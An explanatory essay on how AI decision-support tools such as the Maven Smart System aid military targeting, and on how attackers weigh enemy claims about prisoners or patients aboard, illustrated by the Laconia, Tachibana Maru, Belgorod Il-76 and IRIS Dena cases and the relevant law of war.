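# AI-assisted military targeting when the enemy may be lying about who is aboard

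## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

In war, armed forces may attack enemy warships, military aircraft and supply convoys. These targets sometimes carry people whom the law of war protects, such as prisoners, wounded fighters or civilians. The enemy may announce, truthfully or not, that such people are aboard, and the attacker must then decide how much to trust the claim, since the enemy has good reason to lie. Over the past decade, some armed forces have begun to make such decisions with the help of artificial intelligence software that finds possible targets, ranks them and describes them to officers.

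In an invented case, an air-defence unit picks up a military transport plane flying from an enemy airfield towards a base near the front. The unit's software combines the radar track with satellite images of crates beside the runway and a record of earlier flights. It labels the plane a probable missile delivery, puts it at the top of the target list and recommends a battery to shoot it down. The plane will be out of range in eleven minutes. Two minutes later, the enemy's defence ministry says online that the plane is taking sixty prisoners of war to an exchange. The recommendation on the officer's screen stays the same, because nobody has connected the message to the track.

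The officer now has three questions to answer, and it is easy to run them together.

Whether the claim matters legally depends on who is said to be aboard. If the ministry had announced that the plane was full of soldiers going on leave, the officer could ignore the claim, true or false, because soldiers on leave are still lawful targets. If the plane were a medical aircraft flying under an agreement between the two sides, the law would treat it very differently. Prisoners fall in between, because the law protects them but they are in an enemy military plane. Satellite images cannot settle how far their presence legally restrains the attacker.

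To judge whether the claim is true, the officer needs to know whether the two sides have an exchange planned for today, whether sixty people would fit in the hold beside the crates, and whether this ministry has lied about such flights before.

How much anyone can check depends on the time left. In nine minutes, the officer can perhaps telephone the office that arranges prisoner exchanges, but probably cannot get a drone close enough to look. With a ship that needs four days to cross a sea, there is far more time to check.

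A claim about who is aboard isn't false just because an officer lacks the time to confirm it. Even if the enemy is lying, that alone doesn't justify firing, since the plane might still be an unlawful target for some other reason.

### Two errors and what they cost

The officer can believe a false claim or dismiss a true one.

If the claim is false and the officer holds fire, the missiles reach the front, and the people they kill may include civilians. The enemy also learns that one post online gets a plane through, and will probably try it again. A unit that has fallen for the trick will be less ready to believe the next announcement, so the lie may also endanger real prisoners some months later.

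If the claim is true and the officer fires, sixty people who could neither fight nor leave will die. They are probably the officer's own comrades, since the prisoners an enemy flies to an exchange usually come from the attacker's side. Future exchanges may also collapse. Nobody can undo this error, but if the officer lets the plane land, the attacker may get another chance to strike it, though perhaps not before the crew has unloaded it.

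With the same evidence and time, an officer can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other. Suppose the enemy announces twenty times in a year that prisoners are aboard, and five of the announcements are true while the other fifteen are cover for arms deliveries. An officer who always holds fire lets fifteen deliveries through, and one who always shoots kills prisoners five times. A rule between these extremes produces some of each error. Better evidence or more time can reduce both errors at once, so the main question about any targeting software is whether it provides either.

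### The forms a claim takes

A contents claim is any statement or signal, true or false, about who or what is inside a target. It usually takes one of four forms:

- An emblem, such as a red cross, red crescent or red crystal painted on a hull or fuselage. It marks a medical function and gives no head count, and it works only if a person or a camera gets a clear view. A radar operator a hundred kilometres away sees nothing of it.
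- A radio or diplomatic message, which goes straight to the other side or through a go-between such as a neutral government. It can give a route, a time and a number of passengers, but it has to travel from a ministry down to the battery before it is of any use.
- An electronic identity signal, such as the code that an aircraft's transponder broadcasts. Software can read it at once, and an enemy can imitate it.
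- A public statement, for instance a press release or a post on social media. It is quick and cheap, and it may reach millions of people without reaching the officer who is about to fire.

The timing of a claim about who is aboard matters as much as its form. A claim made before an attack can stop it, but one made afterwards can only affect the investigation and the argument over blame. Russia's statement that Ukrainian prisoners had been aboard an Il-76 transport plane, for example, came after the plane was shot down in January 2024. The absence of a claim proves little about whether prisoners are aboard, because a side that moves them in an ordinary military vehicle may never announce it.

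### The legal terms

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the modern rules on attacks are mainly in Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, with parallel rules in customary law, which binds even states that never joined the treaty. The United States, whose targeting software has drawn the most attention, has signed the protocol but not ratified it.

A protected person is someone the law of war forbids attacking, such as a civilian, a prisoner of war, or a wounded or shipwrecked fighter. A vehicle does not become a protected object just because a protected person is aboard.

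Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from fighters, and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at the military side.

A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation brings a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A military transport plane will nearly always meet this test by its nature, while a civilian ferry would meet it only because of how an army used it.

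Proportionality is the rule against attacks whose expected incidental civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Because "expected" refers to what the attacker could foresee, a warning that arrives in time is relevant even if nobody can prove it. However, the treaty rule covers harm to civilians, and captured soldiers are not civilians, so lawyers have to work out how to weigh harm to sixty prisoners.

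Precautions in attack are the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the attack would be unlawful. Those nine minutes largely determine what is feasible for the officer in the example.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The ICRC describes decision-support systems as computerized tools that inform human decisions with analyses, recommendations and predictions. AI decision-support systems do this with methods such as machine learning. According to *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, those used in targeting may propose targets, calculate expected collateral damage, or suggest a course of action. The damage estimate should include the sixty prisoners. If nobody enters them, the software will count only the plane's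 military crew, and its estimate of civilian harm may well be zero.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some definitions include landmines. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare autonomous weapons with AI decision-support systems by dividing targeting into four phases: setting goals, finding and listing targets, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons work only in the attack phase. Decision-support systems can work in all four, although Blanchard and Bruun think their use in setting goals is still mostly aspirational.

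An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something interrupts it, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake causes harm only if a person accepts its output and acts on it. That person may not catch the mistake. Blanchard and Bruun warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Some equipment, such as the American Patriot air-defence missile, can be either. In its manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected. In its "auto-fire" mode, the system engages by itself, so a contents claim such as the ministry's message can save the prisoners only if somebody hears it and switches the mode, or otherwise stops the launch, in time. In manual mode an operator is already deciding whether to launch, but still has to receive the message and realise that it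 concerns this track and not another on the screen.

### How widely armed forces use these systems

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a single map-based display that combines satellite and drone images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Image-recognition models draw boxes around possible targets. A user can pick one, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. Human analysts remain responsible for checking the models' labels.

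The war on Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. That is about one target every 86 seconds on average, though people could have had longer to consider each one, because many teams work in parallel and planners prepare some targets long in advance. Press reports say a school in Minab was among that first day's targets. After three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures reported by Al-Monitor (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air-defence sites. These totals include targets that people chose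 without software, so they measure the pace of the war better than AI's share in it.

Staffing may matter more than pace for anyone trying to check a claim. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Software can take over sorting images, but it is less clear who in a group of 20 would take a phone call about a prisoner exchange.

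The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and by November the Coast Guard was pursuing it too (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). Many of these users never choose a target, since the system also handles planning and intelligence work.

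Maven's software has been changing. Anthropic's language model, Claude, supplied its text functions until a contract dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. By September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) was describing a fast-tracked migration to other models. Tests of how Maven handled conflicting reports early in 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles them at the end of the year.

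Other countries are also adopting military AI, at different speeds. Ukraine already uses it in its command systems and to help plan operations. In *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026), Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, says the goal is one system that recommends decisions to human commanders from the front line up to strategic headquarters. Blanchard and Bruun cite reports that Israel has used such tools in Gaza, including one that alerts operators when a listed person's phone reaches a given place. Adoption is uneven among NATO's European members, according to *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian defence institute ICDS.

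The case that these tools make attacks faster is much stronger than the case that they make them more accurate. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the figures it gives are for speed, staffing and data volume. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of AI in American targeting in Somalia. She found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, which rose when the technology was introduced. The timing does not prove that the software caused the rise, and the tools used then were cruder than today's.

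## Three claims about people aboard, and what was found

In 1942, an American bomber attacked a German submarine whose captain had truthfully announced that he was rescuing shipwrecked people. In 1945, two American destroyers stopped a Japanese hospital ship and found troops and ammunition in it. In 2024, a missile brought down a Russian transport plane, and Russia announced that 65 Ukrainian prisoners of war had been aboard. The first two cases predate targeting software, and the main investigations of the third do not mention any. But in each case people had to act on what they could learn about who or what was aboard, and enough evidence survives to compare what they knew with what was there.

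### The Laconia survivors, September 1942

On 12 September 1942, the German submarine U-156 sighted the Laconia, a British liner serving as a troopship, in the South Atlantic. The historian Roger Moorhouse writes in Aspects of History's *War is War, Alas!* that the submarine's commander, Werner Hartenstein, saw she was armed, blacked out and zigzagging, and judged her a legitimate target. After dark he fired two torpedoes from about 1,500 metres.

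Hartenstein found out who was aboard the ship he had torpedoed when his crew heard Italian voices in the water. According to Helgason's *The Laconia Incident*, it had been carrying about 1,800 Italian prisoners of war and their 160 Polish guards, as well as 136 crew, 268 military passengers and some 80 civilians. Italy was Germany's ally, so most of the people aboard were on his side.

His crew began pulling people out of the sea, and he radioed for help. The next morning he also broadcast an uncoded message in English, giving his position and promising not to attack any ship that came to help the survivors, provided that nobody attacked him.

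According to the war diary of the German U-boat command (BdU, 1942), by 16 September the submarine had four full lifeboats in tow and was flying a large Red Cross flag. The staff wrote the diary for their own use, so they had little reason to invent the flag, but they were relying on Hartenstein's reports.

That day an American B-24 bomber from Ascension Island flew over. An account from the Naval Submarine League, an American association, describes what happened next. Hartenstein had his crew signal to the plane by lamp, in English, that this was a German submarine with English survivors, and ask whether a rescue ship was in sight. A British air force officer among the survivors then signalled that soldiers, civilians, women and children from the Laconia were aboard. Apparently nobody in the plane knew Morse code well enough to read either message.

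The bomber's commander radioed his base on Ascension for instructions. A young officer there consulted a superior and replied, "Sink Sub." The plane made three runs at about 250 feet. After the first, the Germans cut the lifeboats loose. One bomb from the second run hit a lifeboat and capsized another. The German diary records five bombings, which may be a count of bombs rather than runs.

Histories of the incident often say that the British in Freetown picked up the open broadcast and thought it might be a ruse. That was a reasonable worry, because a ship that stopped to pick up survivors would have been an easy target for a submarine. But it doesn't explain the bombing. The American bomber's crew never read the lamp signals, so they can't have disbelieved them. The order from Ascension doesn't show whether the officers there took the flag for a trick, had never heard of the broadcast, or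 thought that an enemy submarine should be sunk whoever was standing on it.

They did have a reason to want U-156 sunk. Flying a red cross did not make it a hospital ship, and it could have gone back to torpedoing ships as soon as it had handed over its passengers. But the claim was true, and the bomber's crew could see much of the proof, because people in open lifeboats are easier to see than people in a hold.

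The bombs put both periscopes out of action for a time, but the submarine survived. Hartenstein gave up the rescue and put the survivors he had aboard back into the water. U-boat command told him to take no further part in the rescue, and reminded all its boats that their own safety came first, even if that meant breaking off rescues ruthlessly. It wanted him to keep only the Italians aboard and hand them over to the French. The next day Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, ordered his crews to stop trying to rescue people from ships they sank, so the attack also harmed people whose ships were sunk later.

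### The Tachibana Maru, August 1945

Japan had designated the Tachibana Maru, a vessel of 1,772 tons, as a hospital ship in October 1943. Her red cross was a claim about who was aboard, and American forces normally accepted such markings. In June 1945, Washington had told the British that its forces avoided interfering with enemy hospital ships unless there was prima facie evidence of a flagrant violation of the international conventions. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Special War Problems Division* (1945) also records why this suited the Americans, who thought Japan was unlikely to interfere with Allied hospital ships unless Allied ships had attacked Japanese hospital ships first.

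Although hospital ships are protected, the law lets a warship stop and search them. In late July, the US Navy sent the destroyers Charrette and Conner to search one. According to USS Charrette's *Action Report* (1945), the ships took on Marines, three Japanese interpreters, hand grenades, barbed wire and portable radios, and trained a prize crew to take over a captured ship. The Charrette's medical officer later called the boarding a routine check, but the preparations suggest that somebody expected trouble. Neither his report nor the captain's includes the intelligence behind the mission.

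Patrol aircraft had been reporting the hospital ship's position, course and speed since 31 July, which let the destroyers plan an interception. The Charrette picked her up on radar on the evening of 2 August, at 35,000 yards (about 32 kilometres), and sighted her lights five minutes later. The destroyers followed her all night from some miles away and closed in at dawn. When the Charrette signalled her to stop at 06:37, people on deck were throwing things over the side, apparently in weighted bags. The boarding party went aboard at 06:58.

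At first, much of what they found fitted the claim. The ship was said to have 1,500 patients and crew aboard, and the wards were full of men lying with their eyes closed. The medical officer, L. M. Cartall, found thousands of ampoules of vitamins in several large boxes marked with red crosses and labelled as medical supplies. The vitamins made sense because the ship's roster turned out to list 550 men with beriberi, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin B1.

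But Cartall also thought that most of the patients looked healthy, and the officer leading the party reported this to the Charrette at 07:15. The division commander told him to keep searching. At 07:50, 52 minutes after boarding, the party found mortar shells in boxes with the same red crosses and kind of label as the boxes of vitamins.

If the party had checked a few boxes and left, it would have confirmed a false claim. The vitamins were real, but they were weak evidence, because anyone hiding shells among medical stores needs some genuine medical stores. The number of men aboard and their state of health were much stronger evidence. The USS Charrette's *Report on Japanese Hospital Ship TACHIBANA MARU* (Cartall, 1945) sets out this evidence, much of it from a cooperative junior Japanese doctor. He said that the ship had never carried more than 700 patients, its normal maximum, since he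 joined it in December 1944. It now had more than 1,500, with three doctors and 33 medical orderlies. It had no operating room, laboratory or isolation ward, although the roster listed 60 cases of pulmonary tuberculosis. Every patient could walk to the toilet unaided. Nobody was giving the beriberi patients any of the vitamins.

Armed Marines were aboard within five minutes of the discovery, and the destroyers took the ship to Morotai, an island in Allied hands. Working parties there unloaded about 30 tons of ammunition, some 400 rifles and carbines, 15 light machine guns, 45 small "knee mortars" and four pieces of field artillery. The search was slow even with the ship in port and under guard. In one living compartment, the men had been sleeping on top of weapons, and the Americans didn't find the machine guns there until the fourth day, after they had removed nearly all the gear. When the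 men came ashore they formed ranks on command, and Cartall concluded that "troops" was a better word for them than "patients".

He may have been slightly too sure of that. People with malaria or beriberi can often walk, and the junior doctor said that these men had spent up to six months in a hospital in the Kai Islands and that only the fittest had been chosen for the voyage. George Koshi, a lawyer who later defended members of the ship's company, remembered some of the passengers as sick and half-starved, although they were organised as a regimental combat team. He was speaking more than fifty years afterwards, in Densho's *George Koshi Interview* (1997). If Koshi was right, the ship was carrying patients even though she was falsely presented as a hospital ship, and an inspector who asked only whether anyone was ill would have let her go.

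State Department officials told the Navy that they saw no legal objection to the seizure if an investigation confirmed the violation. Koshi contradicted himself slightly about the trial that followed, saying first that everyone was convicted and then that there were some acquittals. He put the captain's sentence at only about seven years and other sentences at three to seven. After the war, he took a holiday trip on the Tachibana Maru, by then a passenger vessel, and found the same captain in command.

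Nobody fired a shot at the ship, and about 1,500 men became prisoners instead of drowning or reaching the front. Patrol aircrews had consistently reported a Japanese hospital ship, and they were right about everything visible from the air. A modern image-recognition model would probably have labeled it the same way.

### The Il-76 near Belgorod, January 2024

On 24 January 2024, shortly after 10:15 Kyiv time, a Russian Il-76 military transport plane crashed near the village of Yablonovo in Russia's Belgorod region, which borders Ukraine. Russia's defence ministry said on Telegram that Ukraine had shot it down, killing six crew members, three escorts and 65 Ukrainian servicemen on their way to a prisoner exchange (quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian Defence Ministry*, 2024). Within about three hours of the crash, Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, published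 65 names.

By then Ukrainian media had reported the shootdown as a success. Military sources told the news site Ukrainska Pravda that the plane had been carrying S-300 air-defence missiles, which Russia also fires at ground targets. The day before, strikes on Kharkiv, about 30 kilometres from the border, had killed 11 people and injured more than 75. There were now two claims about what was aboard the plane, both from people with a reason to make them, and no outsider could examine either.

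Ukrainian officials were more careful than their sources. In a statement that day, reported in Ukrinform's *Ukraine intelligence*, military intelligence confirmed that the two sides had planned an exchange and said that Ukraine had no reliable information about who, or how many people, had been on the plane.

Journalists also had doubts, which Novaya Gazeta Europe collected in the first days. Photographs of the crash site showed no bodies. The plane seemed to be flying away from the Ukrainian border when it fell. Some of the men on Simonyan's list had apparently come home in an exchange on 3 January.

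Most of these doubts soon weakened. Novaya Gazeta Europe pointed out that a plane can turn for many reasons before it lands. Within two days, Ukraine's Coordination Headquarters for the Treatment of Prisoners of War, which arranges exchanges, confirmed that all 65 men on the list had been due home on 24 January, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia releases list of prisoners allegedly supposed to be returned to Ukraine* (2024). NikVesti's *The Russian Federation did not return the people* reports that on 31 January Russia returned other prisoners who had been due on 24 January, but not those 65.

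#### What Ukraine had been told

The most important dispute is over prior notice, which Russian officials have described in different ways. On the day of the crash, the defence ministry said Ukraine's leaders knew from "established practices" that prisoners would arrive at Belgorod airfield on a military transport plane, according to WHYY's *Russia claims Ukraine shot down a military plane carrying Ukrainian POWs*. The next day, Russia's representative told the Security Council that Ukraine had known the route and the method of transport, according to the UN record of the meeting. Russia's Investigative Committee later said that Ukrainian military intelligence and the armed forces had been "reliably informed" that prisoners would be delivered to the exchange point on the day of the crash.

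The committee's version is the most modest, and Ukraine hardly disputes it. Someone can know that prisoners will reach a border crossing on Wednesday without knowing which plane they are in. Past practice doesn't show this either, since Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia moves prisoners to exchanges by air, rail and road. It also says that Russia had previously asked Ukraine to keep the airspace near Belgorod safe during a stated period, but did not do so this time.

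The longest public investigation so far is *A year of silence* (2025) by the Media Initiative for Human Rights, a Ukrainian organisation that interviewed about four dozen witnesses and experts for it. The investigation found no evidence that Russia had told Ukraine about the flight. Its military sources said the two sides had agreed a ceasefire only around the exchange point, on the border between Belgorod region and Ukraine's Sumy region. The airport was outside that area, and the plane's transponder was most likely off.

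The same sources said that the air-defence forces near Kharkiv did not know an exchange was planned, but had intelligence that Il-76s were bringing S-300 missiles to Belgorod. American officials gave the New York Times a similar account. They thought Ukraine had probably acted on weak intelligence, because this plane had carried missiles before (Amran 2024, *NYT*). They also believed the Ukrainian military had not known that prisoners might be aboard (Brovko, *NYT*).

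Elsewhere in the Ukrainian military, people did know about the exchange. The mother of one of the 65, a sailor named Roman, told the Media Initiative that somebody from his unit had phoned her at about eight o'clock the evening before to congratulate her and say that her son would be in Ukraine the next day. If both accounts are right, a mother in Odesa knew about the exchange when the air defenders near Kharkiv did not. There can be good reasons to keep an exchange secret from most of the army. Knowing about it would not have identified the plane, but it would have given the air defenders a reason to ask about it.

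It isn't clear that anyone could have answered them. By Ukraine's account, the exchange officials knew that prisoners were coming but not how. At most, they could have said that the plane might be carrying prisoners.

#### The plane that turned back

Andrey Kartapolov, who chairs the defence committee of Russia's lower house, said soon after the crash that a second plane with 80 prisoners aboard had turned round in time. Two men later freed in an exchange have described such a flight to the Media Initiative. Andriy Stepanov, a colonel in Ukraine's border guard, said that on 23 January guards took him out of a detention centre in southern Russia. The next morning they taped his hands and eyes and put him on the floor of an Il-76. About an hour into the flight, the guards began shouting that Ukraine had shot down a plane with prisoners of war. He felt the plane turn, and some hours later it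 landed where it had started. Ian Bordianu, who had been held in a different prison, gave much the same account.

These two witnesses have no obvious motive to help Russia's case, and their evidence is strong that Russia was using military transport planes to move prisoners for that day's exchange. It is weaker on what happened to the other plane, because they knew only what the guards had shouted. The figure of 80 is unconfirmed. Stepanov spoke of 13 men getting off, but the prisoners were blindfolded and could not count everyone on board. Intelligence sources told the Media Initiative that two other planes bound for Belgorod were ordered to divert after the crash, but it could not establish that these were the planes carrying prisoners.

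#### The bodies

In November 2024, Russia returned remains that it said came from the crash. According to the Media Initiative, 62 of the 563 bodies that reached Ukraine on 8 November were from this group, and Russia sent three more to occupied Mariupol, saying the men's relatives lived there, for a total of 65. Ukrainian officials have given later dates for the handover. Ruslan Abbasov, deputy director of the interior ministry's forensic centre, said his experts received the remains on 29 November, in 62 packages containing 527 fragments. UNN's *The disaster of the Russian Il-76* reports that they obtained a DNA profile from every fragment.

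In early January 2025, investigators reported more than 50 matches with relatives and said that six bodies had not yet been identified. In February, Bohdan Okhrimenko, head of the Coordination Headquarters secretariat, gave a figure of nearly 50. Ukrinform's *Il-76 crash* explains that he was counting preliminary matches among families who had contacted his office, which may account for the difference. Either count covers most of the returned remains, as Tyshchenko (2025) also reports in *Majority of remains believed to be Ukrainian POWs killed in IL-76 crash*. Either count also suggests that the American officials quoted by Brovko were wrong in their early guess that Russia had exaggerated the number of prisoners aboard, if there were any.

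DNA identifies the remains but does not establish where or how the men died. The Media Initiative took this gap seriously because Russia has repeatedly returned the bodies of prisoners who were tortured in captivity, and has not let outside experts visit the crash site. The fragments were in such poor condition that experts could not fully establish the cause of death, according to the organisation's law-enforcement sources. On the first anniversary of the crash, the investigators were still not prepared to say that the plane had been carrying prisoners.

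But other explanations are hard to reconcile with the organisation's own evidence. It found witnesses who had seen at least 21 of the listed men in Russian detention, some of them on 22 or 23 January, and who described their health as generally satisfactory. Tetiana Katrychenko, one of the investigators, told Media Center Ukraine (2025) that the men were alive on 23 January and that guards had taken them from their cells, probably for the exchange. If they did not die on the plane, Russia must have killed dozens of healthy prisoners within days of moving them, and had their names ready within hours of a crash it had not foreseen.

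That would be less far-fetched if Russia had shot down its own plane, which Andrii Yakovliev, a lawyer whom the Media Initiative consulted, thinks is possible. The investigators note in support that the Russian negotiators who normally fly with prisoners were not aboard, but this is weak evidence, and the evidence against the idea is better. Russia's Investigative Committee says it found pieces of two missiles from the American Patriot system, which Ukraine uses, including a fragment in one of the bodies. Russia has an obvious interest in that finding, but American officials, who did not, also attributed the crash to a Patriot when they spoke to the New York Times.

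Joris Melkert, an aviation specialist at Delft University of Technology, told the Media Initiative that the plane's crash path fits a standard departure from Belgorod airport. A departing plane would probably not have been bringing prisoners to the exchange. But Melkert said the path indicates a departure only if the plane was hit at about 1,000 metres or lower, where it could not have turned round before crashing. At 4,000 metres, the height Russia gives, a damaged plane could have turned a full circle, and its final heading would be weak evidence of where it was going. Four thousand metres is high for a plane about to land, though pilots in a war zone sometimes stay high and descend steeply over the airfield. The flight recorder should show whether the plane was arriving or departing, but Russian investigators hold it.

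The Ukrainian government has since gone further than the Media Initiative did. In a statement apparently issued on the second anniversary, in January 2026, the Coordination Headquarters described the 65 as compatriots who died on the Il-76, and said their names would go into a Book of Memory for defenders who died in Russian captivity. Ukrinform's *Names of 65 fallen Ukrainian POWs from Il-76 crash* quotes the statement, which blames Russia for creating the conditions for the disaster and for blocking an independent international investigation. The admission goes against Ukraine's interest, because Ukraine would have been better off if the plane had been full of missiles, but it is still the judgment of one of the two governments and not the result of an independent inquiry.

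No such inquiry has had access to the site. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) could not establish the circumstances without it, according to its *Report on human rights situation in Ukraine* (2024), and Russia reportedly also kept the Red Cross from investigating. It therefore remains unproven who gave the order to fire and what that person knew, whether missiles were in the hold with the prisoners, and whether Russia withheld a warning on purpose or through carelessness. It is now very likely that most or all of the 65 men were aboard.

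### Time, access and prior notice

The Americans who stopped the Tachibana Maru had days to plan, and then more than ten hours between first seeing her on radar and boarding her. A ship doing ten knots can't outrun a destroyer and can be ordered to stop, while a plane coming in to land is out of reach within minutes. But extra time helps only if someone uses it to ask who is aboard. Hartenstein's broadcast was already three days old when the B-24's crew radioed Ascension. They had time to wait for a reply, but the one they got was about the submarine and not the people on it.

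The Tachibana Maru was the only one of the three targets that the other side could board, and even then it took 52 minutes to discover the truth and several more days to establish its full extent. The bomber's crew had partial access to the Laconia survivors, which should have been enough because the people who mattered were in plain view. Ukraine had no access to the Il-76 before the shot and has had none to the crash site since. Its experts have been able to study only the remains that Russia chose to send.

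Prior notice is harder to compare. Hartenstein radioed everyone in range, but that did not protect the people he had rescued. Japan also gave notice, with a red cross, but it was false. On 24 January 2024, both governments knew that prisoners were being moved, but Ukraine says nobody had told it which plane not to attack. A Russian warning alone would not have settled the matter, since it could have been cover for a load of missiles. But Russia could have sent the prisoners' names along with the time and route. Ukraine already knew at least some of the names, because somebody had been telephoning the families the night before, so its exchange office would have had something to check before the plane came into range.

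## When the people aboard change what may lawfully be attacked

Early on 4 March 2026, the American submarine USS Charlotte torpedoed an Iranian frigate, the IRIS Dena, about 20 nautical miles off the south coast of Sri Lanka. The frigate, which was returning from a naval exercise and fleet review in India, sank within two or three minutes. Sri Lankan rescuers picked up 32 survivors and more than 80 bodies. Iran puts the death toll at 104, according to its state broadcaster Press TV in *Iran vows to avenge 104 sailors martyred in US torpedoing of frigate* (2026).

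Iran's deputy foreign minister protested that the Dena had come at India's invitation and said, "It was ceremonial. It was unloaded. It was unarmed." This claim was about weapons, not people, but it raises the same legal question as a claim about prisoners, which is whether the attack was unlawful if the claim was true.

The claim that the ship was unarmed may not have been true. In the days after the sinking, neither government had officially confirmed whether her weapons were loaded, according to *Strike on Iranian Frigate Triggers Debate Over Law, Morality and Congressional Authority* (2026). India's account of the exercise mentioned anti-aircraft firing by the ships taking part, which does not fit a general ban on ammunition. In October, an Iranian judicial official said that a recording of the ship's last communications showed she was unarmed and on a training mission (Press TV, *‘We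 are not armed’*, 2026). If the crew was talking to the Americans, the Americans heard the claim before they fired. Iranian officials have said that the attack came without warning, while other reports say the submariners twice told the crew to abandon ship.

### Why an unarmed warship is still a target

Most of the naval lawyers who wrote about the sinking thought the claim made no difference even if it was true. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship by its ownership, markings, commander and crew discipline, not by whether it carries weapons. According to Just Security's *Sinking Iran’s Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare* (2026), no state and no expert manual on naval warfare requires a warship to be armed or taking part in operations before an enemy may attack it.

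One of those manuals is the Newport Manual, a restatement of the law by naval-law experts. Under it, an enemy may attack a warship anywhere outside neutral waters, "regardless of the composition of the crew or passengers on board". Lawyers call this approach platform-based. On land, a commander mostly has to ask whether a particular person is a fighter or a civilian. At sea, the commander identifies the kind of vessel and treats the people inside as sharing its status, as McLaughlin (2025) explains in *Some current (and enduring) challenges in the application and interpretation*. The ICRC's *The humanity compass* (2025) traces this approach to the first treaties on naval war, from 1856 to 1907, which dealt largely with the status of ships.

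The rule affects proportionality. Kraska (2025), in *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea*, writes that protected persons aboard a warship are not themselves lawful targets, but that the attacker need not count them when judging whether the expected harm is excessive. Only people and objects near the ship count. As an example, he cites two merchant ships anchored off Latakia that Israeli forces sank while fighting Syrian missile boats close by in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. On his reading, if the Dena had been carrying two hundred civilian guests from the fleet review, the attacker would not have had to count any of them, but would have had to count three people in a fishing boat alongside.

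Kraska justifies the rule on the grounds that civilians rarely get caught up in fighting at sea. That is a reasonable basis for a general rule, but it is weaker when someone has credibly told the attacker that this ship is an exception. The rule also comes largely from manuals written by experts and not signed by states. Kraska, who leads the work on the Newport Manual, thinks the older San Remo Manual of 1994 defines military objectives at sea wrongly.

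Critics of the sinking thought the Dena's situation did matter. Singh (2026), in *Sinking Of IRIS Dena And Rules-Based Order*, points out that she was about 1,700 nautical miles from Iran's nearest coast and that the Americans tried no alternative to sinking her. Singh, a retired Indian major general, also complains that navies may now hesitate to accept invitations to exercises. The National Iranian American Council, an advocacy group, argued in *The Sinking of the IRIS Dena* that she was probably not a lawful target because she was outside the area of active hostilities and may have been unarmed. A former head of the Irish Defence Forces also thought the sinking appeared unlawful, according to The Journal's *US sinking of Iranian warship with 180 on board 'appears unlawful'*.

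The critics have the weaker case on the law of targeting. Singh relies on the San Remo Manual, but it lists enemy warships as military objectives and makes no exception for unarmed ones. The law also does not confine naval war to a particular area. In 1982, a British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano outside the zone that Britain had declared around the Falklands, and the legal objections to that attack have not held up well. Kraska defended the attack on the Dena again in *The US Submarine Attack on the IRIS Dena Complied with the Law* (2026), as one would expect of someone who teaches at the US Naval War College. But Marko Milanovic, a law professor who thinks the American and Israeli attacks on Iran clearly violate the UN Charter, also called the ship "a clear military target" in ClickOrlando's *The US attack on an Iranian warship did not violate international law*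 (2026). *A Torpedo in the Trade Lanes* (Parker, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about the ship.

The critics could make a stronger argument from the definition of a military objective, which requires a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. They could question the advantage of sinking a frigate that had no munitions and was so far away. The usual answer is that she could return to Iran and reload. She was less than five days away at 15 knots, and the war was four days old. That answer is convincing unless the war was about to end, and nobody could have known that.

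A sailor aboard a warship is a lawful target but becomes a protected person once shipwrecked and in the water. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires both sides to take all possible measures to search for the shipwrecked after an engagement. Lawyers disagree about whether the Charlotte or other American forces did enough. Kraska says American forces gave the Sri Lankans the location. Just Security found less public evidence of a call, but concluded that the Dena's own distress signal had made one unnecessary.

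### Ships and aircraft exempt from attack

A warship stops being a lawful target when her crew surrenders, for example by hauling down the flag or taking to the lifeboats. A few other vessels are already exempt because of what they do. The lists in the manuals include hospital ships, small coastal fishing boats, rescue craft and cartel ships, which carry prisoners to an exchange under an agreement between the two sides. The San Remo list also covers passenger ships while carrying only civilians.

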